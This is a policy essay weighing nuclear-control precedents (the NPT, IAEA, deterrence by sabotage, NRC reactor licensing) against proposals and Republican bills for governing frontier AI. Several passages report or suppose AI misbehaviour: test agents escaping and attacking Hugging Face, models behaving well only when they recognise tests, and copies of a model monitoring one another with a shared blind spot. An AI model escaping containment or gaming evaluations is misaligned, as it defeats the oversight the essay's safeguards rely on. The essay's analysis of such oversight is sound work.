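An American offer to freeze frontier AI at today's level would probably look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. The United States leads in models and chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A freeze that left American chip controls in place could make that gap permanent. To avoid Baruch's mistake, Washington would have to offer something China values, such as more chips under inspection, before China gave up its chance to catch up.

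Whether the two countries are mutually vulnerable depends on the danger. Neither has shown that it could use AI to destroy the other, so there is not yet an equivalent of the nuclear standoff of the 1960s. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean. But both countries are already exposed to accidents and criminals. Agents that escaped from an American test could attack a Chinese company as easily as they attacked Hugging Face, and an engineered epidemic would reach both populations. The two countries could cooperate on these dangers without either having to accept second place.

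A government's willingness to accept limits also depends on what it expects to happen if it wins the AI race. At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits while it is ahead, but one that expects to lose control of such a system gains nothing by building it first.

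### Three proposals built on nuclear precedents

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its supporters want it to set safety standards, do technical research and check that countries comply. The chief objection is that inspectors cannot make a government obey, as North Korea demonstrated. Another is that an AI agency set up before a treaty would depend on countries volunteering for inspection. The IAEA existed for 13 years before the nonproliferation treaty gave it authority to inspect the entire peaceful nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. Many of the scholars in Hatz's review therefore expect several overlapping institutions instead of one central body.

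Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, under agreed norms of use, and share the benefits with the rest. This could require less intrusive monitoring than a ban. Its main weakness is that it would permanently divide the world into countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not. India refused to join the NPT because of the same kind of division. The division would also be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT could close its list of nuclear-weapon states in 1967 because bombs stayed difficult to make, but the compute needed to match a given AI model keeps falling, so excluded countries could reach the prohibited level a few years later with ordinary equipment.

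**Deterrence by sabotage.** Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage would deter any country from seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence. Rivals could disrupt that country's training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. The strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and make America more competitive.

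The difficulty with the deterrence proposal is knowing when to act. Nuclear retaliation answers an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, on the word of spies. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to gain dominance. Suppose also that an intelligence service would notice 80% of the time if it were true, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

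*(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.*

Seven in ten alarms would be false, and acting on a false alarm could start a war. These figures are invented, but the real ones may not be much better. OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its own agents were doing to Hugging Face, and a foreign spy would usually see less than the company does.

Deterrence by sabotage may appeal to a conservative who dislikes international bodies, since it needs no treaty or licence. But it would still involve the federal government deeply in private business. If American data centres became legitimate targets for foreign sabotage, the government would have to help defend them and would want a say in how companies ran them.

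### Deregulation at home and a narrow deal abroad

Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, offered the House committee a position that fits limited government better than most. Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued that the United States is in two races with China, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. The first is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted to win it through "deregulation and acceleration". The second is towards superintelligence, and he called it "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them.

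Beall recommended preparing for the second race. He said Congress should set up a classified programme to measure the risk that people would lose control of AI or turn it into a weapon. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China about limits on superintelligence, provided both sides could verify them. He was open to a treaty and compared the situation to the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

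Treating the race to superintelligence as separate from the wider AI race lets a conservative oppose most AI regulation and still support a single agreement on superintelligence. In practice, the same companies compete in both races, often with the same chips and models, so verifying limits on superintelligence would mean checking the firms that Beall wants to free from most regulation.

Beall also used nuclear power as a warning. He suggested that a laissez-faire approach had led to an accident and then to "massive regulatory overcorrection", and argued that modest federal guardrails now could prevent the same outcome for AI. The laissez-faire description is doubtful, since federal licensing of reactors began 25 years before Three Mile Island. But his political point does not depend on it, because legislators who act in the weeks after a disaster are unlikely to write narrow rules.

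At the same hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked which norms should be non-negotiable in an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Mahnken replied that the world was "so far from that" because nobody knew how AI would develop.

On 29 November 2026, Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania called for international guardrails on AI. Without them, he said, the world would end up in a "very, very dangerous place", according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* (2026). Fitzpatrick is one of the most moderate Republicans in the House, so his support is weak evidence of how believers in limited government would react. WHP 580's *Fitzpatrick Calls For Global AI Guardrails* (2026), a radio station's account of the interview, compares AI with climate issues, which one country's restrictions also cannot solve alone. That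 comparison supports cooperation, but many conservatives would find it less appealing than a comparison with nuclear weapons.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments have started with communication. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November.

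Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, Euronews, 2026). Ng described a warm meeting that left large disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

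The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved before any major military operation begins. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement would be hard to verify, because an inspector could not easily tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

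These steps resemble nuclear agreements other than the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis and five years before the NPT opened for signature. A closer precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a country to warn others if an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, and it lists the facts to report, including the time, place and likely cause.

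The AI channel lacks this kind of detail. The governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can also warn a rival only about incidents it knows of, so the channel could go unused during the next break-in unless American companies have to report serious incidents to Washington quickly. Even this modest agreement therefore gives a conservative a reason to accept a federal reporting duty, though not a licensing requirement.

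Exchanging test methods may be harder than sending alerts. Hatz describes a study by Ding (2024) of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A test for whether a model can help make a pathogen has the same problem, because anyone who reads a good test learns what to look for.

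### Sovereignty and the Senate

Many conservatives object to treaty bodies on principle, because officials whom Americans did not elect and cannot remove would write or interpret rules for American companies. A treaty can also enlarge federal power at home. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress could carry out a treaty on migratory birds even if it lacked the power to pass such a law without one. The Chemical Weapons Convention is another of the models Al Ramiah and colleagues cite. Prosecutors later used the law implementing it against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handles and mailbox. The Court threw out her conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover a local assault.

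Supporters reply that a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, which gives voters a say and means that a president's party can rarely approve one alone. The Senate approved the NPT by 83 votes to 15 in 1969 but rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. American courts have also been unwilling to let foreign bodies make domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made by the parties to an ozone treaty after ratification did not bind the Environmental Protection Agency as law.

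The NPT requires unusually little of the United States, which, as a nuclear-weapon state, does not have to accept international inspections. It has volunteered its civilian sites for inspection but can exclude any that matter to national security. An AI agreement with China could not easily give American data centres a similar exemption, because China would demand one too, and neither side could then verify much.

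Supporters also argue that a treaty could replace wider controls at home. It might do so for export licences, if inspections made some bans unnecessary. It would be less likely to remove the need for domestic rules, because the government would have to make its own companies comply. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe (2024) modelled on Eisenhower's speech, includes domestic regulation of frontier AI among its three commitments, along with sharing AI's benefits and denying chips to countries that stay out. Unlike an act of Congress, a treaty could offer conservatives reciprocity, with American companies accepting limits only if their Chinese competitors did too.

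The Senate's power to approve treaties protects voters only if presidents submit their agreements as treaties. Trump and Xi's understandings on AI are not treaties, and neither was the 2015 agreement with Iran, which President Obama made and President Trump abandoned without a treaty vote. An alert channel hardly needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into American data centres has a stronger case for legislative approval, and Congress could pass a law now that requires congressional approval before any such agreement takes effect.

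## Reactor licensing as an argument against AI licensing

Chip controls and treaties resemble the part of nuclear policy meant to stop weapons from spreading. The approval before release that Trump's allies want is closer to reactor licensing, as is the permit Will Hurd proposed, and conservatives like reactor licensing much less. Many of them blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for nearly ending reactor construction in the United States, and the Trump administration is having the agency rewrite its rules. A proposal to license AI like a nuclear plant can therefore strike them as a reason to leave AI alone.

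### From application to operation

Under the original licensing process, a company needs the NRC's approval before it builds a nuclear plant and again before it runs one. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, reports that 98% of the plants now operating in the United States got their licences this way. The main steps are:

1. **Application.** The company describes the site and the design, analyses possible accidents, and files an environmental report and financial information.
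2. **Review.** NRC staff check the documents and send back questions. A separate committee of reactor experts gives its own opinion.
3. **Hearing.** The law requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, and opponents can contest particular points.
4. **Construction.** The company builds under inspection, completes the design and applies for an operating licence. This second application includes a final safety report and the technical limits within which the plant must run.
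5. **Operation.** The licence lasts up to 40 years and the owner can renew it. Resident inspectors stay at the site.

A company could spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The NRC responded by adding a second route, according to NEI, the industry's trade association. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence that covers construction and operation, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. They can also get a site approved in advance or choose a standard design the NRC has already certified.

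The most important part of an application is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant will be safe enough. Engineers list the ways an accident could start and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every protection against it fails. Suppose a site loses outside power once in 20 years, each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and operators fail one time in ten to restore power before the fuel overheats. The chance of damage to the reactor core from this cause is then

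*1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 a year.*

The engineers add up the estimated frequencies of all such sequences and compare the total with a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Multiplying the generators' failure probabilities is valid only if the generators fail independently, which they did not at Fukushima, where one flood disabled most of the backup generators.

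### Long reviews and small doses

President Trump set out the conservative complaint in Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025 (Federal Register, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)). Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so in Trump's view long reviews bring it more money. He also accused it of guarding against the remotest risks while ignoring pollution and other harms from non-nuclear power.

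His order singled out the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories may not expose a member of the public to more than 100 millirem a year, about as much as ten chest X-rays. ALARA requires them to go below that limit wherever they reasonably can. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that the rule comes from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero.

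The model is hard to prove or refute at low doses. A common estimate is that 100,000 millirem adds about five percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. If the relationship is linear, giving 100 millirem to each of a million people would cause about 50 deaths. But roughly 200,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by several hundred, so no study of them could detect the 50 additional deaths.

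Experts disagree about whether the fault lies in ALARA or in how people apply it. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, called ALARA a "moving target" in an Associated Press report by McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that critics wrongly take it to mean reducing doses at any cost, when it allows trade-offs. Kathryn Higley, who heads a radiation council chartered by Congress, described a worker who wears a respirator to avoid a small dose and risks heat stress that could do more harm. A believer in limited government would also object to the word "reasonably" in ALARA, because a company cannot know in advance what an inspector will think reasonable.

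### How much of the cost came from regulation

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although builders usually expect costs to fall with practice. Mixing different designs did not explain the result, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four main standard designs.

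The researchers then divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. According to the federal database that supplied the figures, much of this came from the rapid growth of safety rules, which led to redesign, repeated work and low morale.

To separate regulation from other causes, the researchers modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. They estimated how much of the rise in its cost came from changes in quantities of material, prices, wages and the amount a worker installed in an hour, and then looked for the causes of those changes. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff interfering directly with construction. Research and design changes accounted for roughly another 30%,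 and most of the rest came from productivity falling for other reasons.

Regulation's true share is probably above 30%. The researchers counted some of the work caused by new quality-assurance rules as research and design, and safety was one purpose of the later design, whose steel shell was five times as thick. But workers at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing tools and materials, which is a failure of management. The model also covers only the direct cost of the containment building, 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so its percentages are only a rough guide to the cost of a whole plant. Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute, which is generally critical of regulation, reviewed the study in *Nuclear Power* and named declining productivity as the problem.

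A faster review would have removed little of the delay at the newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their owners applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The units began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. An 18-month review would have saved a little over two of the sixteen years between the application and the second unit's opening.

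A licence also did not guarantee that a reactor would be built. By 2018 the NRC had issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but utilities started building only four of them and finished only the two at Vogtle. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Projects in France and Finland, under different regulators, also ran far over budget. Trump's count of completed reactors therefore reflects the performance of the whole industry, and the NRC is responsible for only part of that.

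### The safety record

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island gave the two million people nearby an average dose of about one millirem, a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Defenders of strict licensing credit it for this record, while critics think the last few increases in safety were very expensive and saved no lives. Nobody ran the same reactors under looser rules, so the record can't show which side is right.

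The record also owes something to luck. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a liner about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that would have found the hole sooner. If licensing led utilities to burn coal instead, the record also leaves out the people killed by the extra air pollution.

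### The Republican overhaul

The first big reform, the ADVANCE Act of 2024, passed the Senate 88 to 2 with support from both parties, and President Biden signed it. The act requires the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits, and it lowers fees for developers of advanced reactors.

Trump's order went much further. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and capped the hourly fees it could collect. It also called for the NRC to cut staff, though not necessarily in new reactor licensing, and to reconsider ALARA and the no-threshold model. The final rules were due by late November 2026, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

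The NRC finished the first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. Applicants may now use test results from reactors that the Energy or War Department sponsored, if they identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Under a second rule, hearings will start while staff are still reviewing an application, and most should end within about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). Neither rule lowers the standard for getting a licence.

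The larger changes were still proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page revision of the licensing rules. Another proposal would replace ALARA with a graded system that requires more protection as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The dose limits would stay the same, but the standard for radioactive emissions would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary.

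In April 2026 Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the Senate energy committee, introduced a bill with Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania to reduce the NRC's role in regulating experimental reactors. Portuondo (2026) reported in *Lee bill would give DOE broad authority over nuclear test reactors* that the Department of Energy would regulate their safety instead. The bill would also let the department authorise commercial reactors on federal land or for federal purposes, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Lee, McCormick Introduce Nuclear Energy Innovation and Deployment Act* (2026).

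Lee would therefore keep federal oversight of reactors but change which agency does it. His bill would also have the Department of Energy both promote and regulate the same reactors. Congress ended that combination of roles in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. The only American reactor accident to kill people immediately happened in 1961, when three operators died at an Army test reactor in Idaho that was outside the civilian licensing system.

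The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring it to submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this and said the NRC still made its own decisions. The dispute matters to conservatives who fear that officials would trade approvals for favours, because an AI regulator under close presidential control would have more opportunity to do so.

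### What opponents of AI licensing infer

An official who approves a product that later causes a disaster is blamed, but hardly anyone notices when a good product arrives late or never. Opponents of licensing expect this imbalance to make an AI regulator too cautious, as they think it did the NRC. They also expect the rules to favor methods that officials already understand, and the cost of compliance to protect the largest companies.

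Delay would do more damage in AI than in nuclear power because AI changes faster. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to about a fifth in 18 months. A developer that waited that long for approval could find much smaller firms, or a foreign one, offering an equally capable model.

The effect on competition depends on the price of a licence. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application to certify a small reactor design. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but the first project to use it collapsed that November as its expected costs rose. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29,000 chips about 100 days and, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140 million. A $5 million licence would add less than 4% to that, while one as expensive as NuScale's application would more than quadruple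 the total. A high compute threshold would spare start-ups the expense, but only until the regulator lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods.

### Testing the replies

Supporters of AI oversight can answer that the problems with nuclear licensing come from its design rather than from the principle of licensing. Republican policy partly supports this reply, because Trump's order and the ADVANCE Act keep federal licences and try to make them faster. An AI law could include the same fixes from the start: a short deadline, a cap on fees, and credit for tests another agency has already run.

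Still, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not require multi-year reviews. The process slowed as regulators, courts and Congress added to it, and Congress took decades to try to speed it up. A conservative can reasonably ask why an AI agency would stay small when the nuclear one did not. An expiry date, which Trout recommends for his insurance scheme, would help limit its growth.

Another reply is that weapons controls are a separate system, which conservatives do not want to repeal. Executive Order 14300 would make it easier to build a reactor, but it does not legalize owning nuclear weapons. Lee's bill comes closer to the boundary between the two systems because it would turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, though under federal authority. A Republican can consistently want looser reactor licensing and strict control of bomb material.

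When nonproliferation is separated from reactor licensing, the nuclear comparison supports only some AI rules. Nonproliferation is a precedent for guarding model weights against theft and restricting chip exports, because those measures keep a dangerous capability from hostile people. It does not support requiring an American company to prove its product safe before selling it. Anyone who wants that requirement has to show that reactor licensing, or a similar system for aircraft or medicines, has worked well.

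One advantage of licensing as a model is that it deals with accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no one had stolen anything from OpenAI, so guarding the weights more closely would not have stopped them, but inspecting how OpenAI ran its tests might have. Of the nuclear control systems, licensing therefore best fits this kind of failure, even though conservatives trust it least.

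A last reply is that delay matters less if the danger is far greater. This is correct, but its force depends on the numbers. Suppose each month of delay to a frontier model costs the country $2 billion in lost benefits, and a review halves the chance that the model causes $10 trillion in harm. A two-month review then costs $4 billion and an 18-month review $36 billion.

| Chance of disaster without review | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit of a 2-month review | Net benefit of an 18-month review |
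|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | −$3.5 billion | −$35.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 billion | −$31 billion |
| 1% | $50 billion | $46 billion | $14 billion |

These figures are invented, and a longer review might reduce the risk more than a short one. But on these figures, a person who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept only the quick review, while a person who puts it at 1% should accept the slow one too. Much of the disagreement over licensing comes from different estimates of this risk, which nobody can yet check.

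### Proving safety in advance

Some researchers want AI companies to carry the same burden of proof as reactor owners. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a regulator choose categories of risk and set a limit for each. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show that it keeps each risk below the limit. The paper's example limits include a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same chance of a widespread loss of control, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock.

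The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way developers trained it. In one kind of experiment, a novice gives a model feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. Wasil and colleagues would also look at the company, including its information security and readiness for emergencies.

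Limited-government conservatives would need to narrow the proposal, because its sample categories include misinformation and economic shocks. They could keep the method and apply it only to mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

The limits are also less exact than they look, because the table of examples does not specify whether the 1 in 100,000 limit applies per model, per company or per year. If it applies to each model and companies release 100 models over a decade, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000.

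The nuclear limits avoid this problem because they are set relative to known risks. One of the NRC's goals is that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks of death that its neighbours face. If two people in every thousand die of cancer each year, the plant may add two deaths per million. AI has no familiar death rate that a regulator could use to set a similar limit. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for AI, misdescribes the NRC's goal as a chance of less than 0.1% that a reactor raises cancer risks.

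### Can anyone measure the risk?

Testing alone can show that a risk is as low as 1 in 100,000 only if the tests are very numerous and realistic. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A developer would therefore need around 300,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. Computers can run that many short conversations, but a developer cannot run that many trials in which a model is released to the world for a year.

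The tests also have to resemble real use. Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, so a model might behave well only during tests.

Reactor disasters are rare, so engineers estimate their likelihood by combining the failure rates of parts, as in the example of the backup generators. AI developers have no comparable figures for their safeguards, such as how often a model will fail to refuse a request for help with a weapon. Those safeguards may also fail together. If a company uses copies of one model to do the work and to monitor it, both may have the same blind spot, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how quickly a trick can spread among agents.

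In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) trace the problem to the way developers make AI. Engineers design a reactor to a specification, so a regulator can check the reactor against it, but a model's behaviour emerges from training and nobody specifies it in advance. Judge and colleagues nevertheless want an expert agency for AI like those that oversee nuclear power and aviation. They recommend licensing, mandatory disclosure and the power to intervene quickly, along with research into AI that could be mathematically proven safe. A conservative sceptic would find little reassurance in this, because regulators would begin licensing AI before the science existed to make their decisions objective.

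Companies have not solved the problem themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a version of Anthropic's safety policy 10% on using risk modelling to show that its safeguards would keep risk at a tolerable level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that explicit limits would encourage better evaluations, and perhaps competition to produce convincing safety cases. Such competition would also give companies a reason to overstate the certainty of their estimates to regulators.

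Some supporters of requiring proof of safety concede that such proof does not yet exist. *Taking control* would prohibit training above a compute threshold without affirmative evidence of safety, but admits that experts do not know how to provide it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favours holding a single central project strictly to this standard, but warns that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

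Enforcing such a rule literally today would effectively ban new frontier models. If a regulator accepted weaker evidence, officials would have to decide case by case how much was enough, which is the kind of discretion Hayek opposed. People who think the danger is extreme may accept a ban, but they should defend it as a ban, since reactor licensing assumes that a competent applicant can pass.

A narrower licence could set requirements that inspectors can already check. A company could have to show that its weights withstand a specified attack, that its test agents cannot reach the open internet, and that its staff would notice an escape within hours. Meeting these requirements would not establish that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, but a company could know them in advance, and a judge could tell whether it had met them.

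## Republicans who back federal oversight and what their bills take from nuclear control

Republicans in Congress have been writing bills on frontier AI since 2024. Few of these bills would make developers prove that their models are safe. Most would have the government or a private inspector examine the largest models and report the results. Some mention nuclear weapons or give work to nuclear laboratories, but that usually doesn't mean they are modeled on nuclear control.

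### Three uses of "nuclear"

Politicians bring nuclear technology into the AI debate in three ways. Some argue that the federal government should control AI because AI is similar to nuclear technology, which the government already controls. Others want to use nuclear institutions, above all the Energy Department's national laboratories, whose scientists can handle secrets and have powerful computers. And some name nuclear weapons as one of the dangers AI might worsen, for instance by helping someone build a bomb.

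Of the things these bills take from nuclear control, only the analogy depends on AI resembling nuclear technology. A senator can send AI models to a weapons laboratory because its staff have security clearances, and a bill can list nuclear weapons alongside germs and computer viruses without comparing AI to any of them.

The sponsors also differ in their reasons, which include limited government, national security and populism, used here to mean the view that ordinary people need protection from powerful companies.

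| Proposal | Use of "nuclear" | Republican sponsor's main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Will Hurd's plan (2023) | Analogy | National security |
| Romney group's framework and bill (2024) | Danger | National security |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Institution | Populism, with national security |
| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act (2026) | Danger | National rules for catastrophic risks |
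| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | None reported | Human control of AI |
| ATOMIC Act (2026) | Institution and danger | National security, with a warning against over-regulation |

Limited government is nobody's main argument, though it influences several of the bills.

### Hurd's permit and Romney's review office

Hurd is the only one of these Republicans who relied on the analogy. Axios reported that his plan presented AI as a "Cold War with China" and combined the permit for powerful models with export controls and AI on "every mile of our border". This made the permit part of a national-security programme. The plan was also a campaign document, so it did not have to settle how long a review could take or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Axios described Hurd as a moderate who had not topped 1% in national polls, and he left the race that October. His plan is therefore weak evidence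 of what small-government Republicans would accept.

The first congressional proposal to deal only with extreme risks from AI came in April 2024. Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, wrote it with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators left open whether an existing agency, a new one or a coordinating body should carry out the oversight.

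By December they had chosen the Commerce Department. Sen. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who had joined the bill, describes it in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office would write a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models, then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release. Developers would have to meet cybersecurity standards, and cloud companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers. The most advanced data centres would report their owners and locations, much as countries under nuclear safeguards declare their sites.

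The sponsors compared the review to CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. They did not cite a nuclear precedent. CFIUS suits a Republican better than reactor licensing does, because it examines a small share of business deals and lets most of them proceed. Its two main stages last up to 45 days each, which may be where the review's 90 days came from.

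The bill also included a "presumption of approval". A reactor owner has to persuade the NRC that a plant is safe, whereas under this bill officials would have needed a reason to refuse a model. That answers part of the complaint about nuclear licensing, and the deadline answers another part. Whether 90 days is short enough depends on the danger. On the invented figures used earlier for AI licensing, a three-month review costs $6 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so it pays for itself only if that chance is above

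*$6 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.12%.*

The break-even point would be lower if the office worked while the developer was still running its own tests.

Romney's argument narrowed over the year. In April he spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", and in December only of risks to national security. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* supported this claim with warnings from sources including the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and officials at Argonne National Laboratory that advanced AI could enable the development of nuclear and other weapons. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, the same month Romney retired.

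### Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department tests

Josh Hawley of Missouri belongs to the populist wing of the Republican Party. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed licensing AI through an independent body. On 29 September 2025 they introduced a bill that settled for testing, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. FedScoop noted that President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety at the time.

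The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, though its text does not contain the word "nuclear". It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over the system's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without meeting those duties, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, a full year of fines at that minimum would be less than 2% of revenue, so the deterrent would depend on how much more a court was willing to impose.

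This release ban is weaker than a licence because the bill sets no standard a model must pass. A company could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. But the bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests. If officials kept asking for more material, a developer could be unsure whether it had complied, and that uncertainty might delay a release as effectively as a formal refusal.

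Hawley's populism shows in the list of "adverse AI incidents" the department would test for. It includes loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon, but also a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A narrow exception to limited government would leave out the labour market. The definition of loss of control is also very broad, including any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 50. A loose definition wastes some effort in a programme that only gathers data, but it would do more damage if Congress later copied it into a law that gave the government power to block models.

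Congress might well do that, since the bill tells the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The plan must cover licensing requirements and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The programme must also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Federal ownership was the nuclear policy of 1946, which Republicans helped end in 1954, and a believer in limited government is unlikely to want officials to bring it back as an option.

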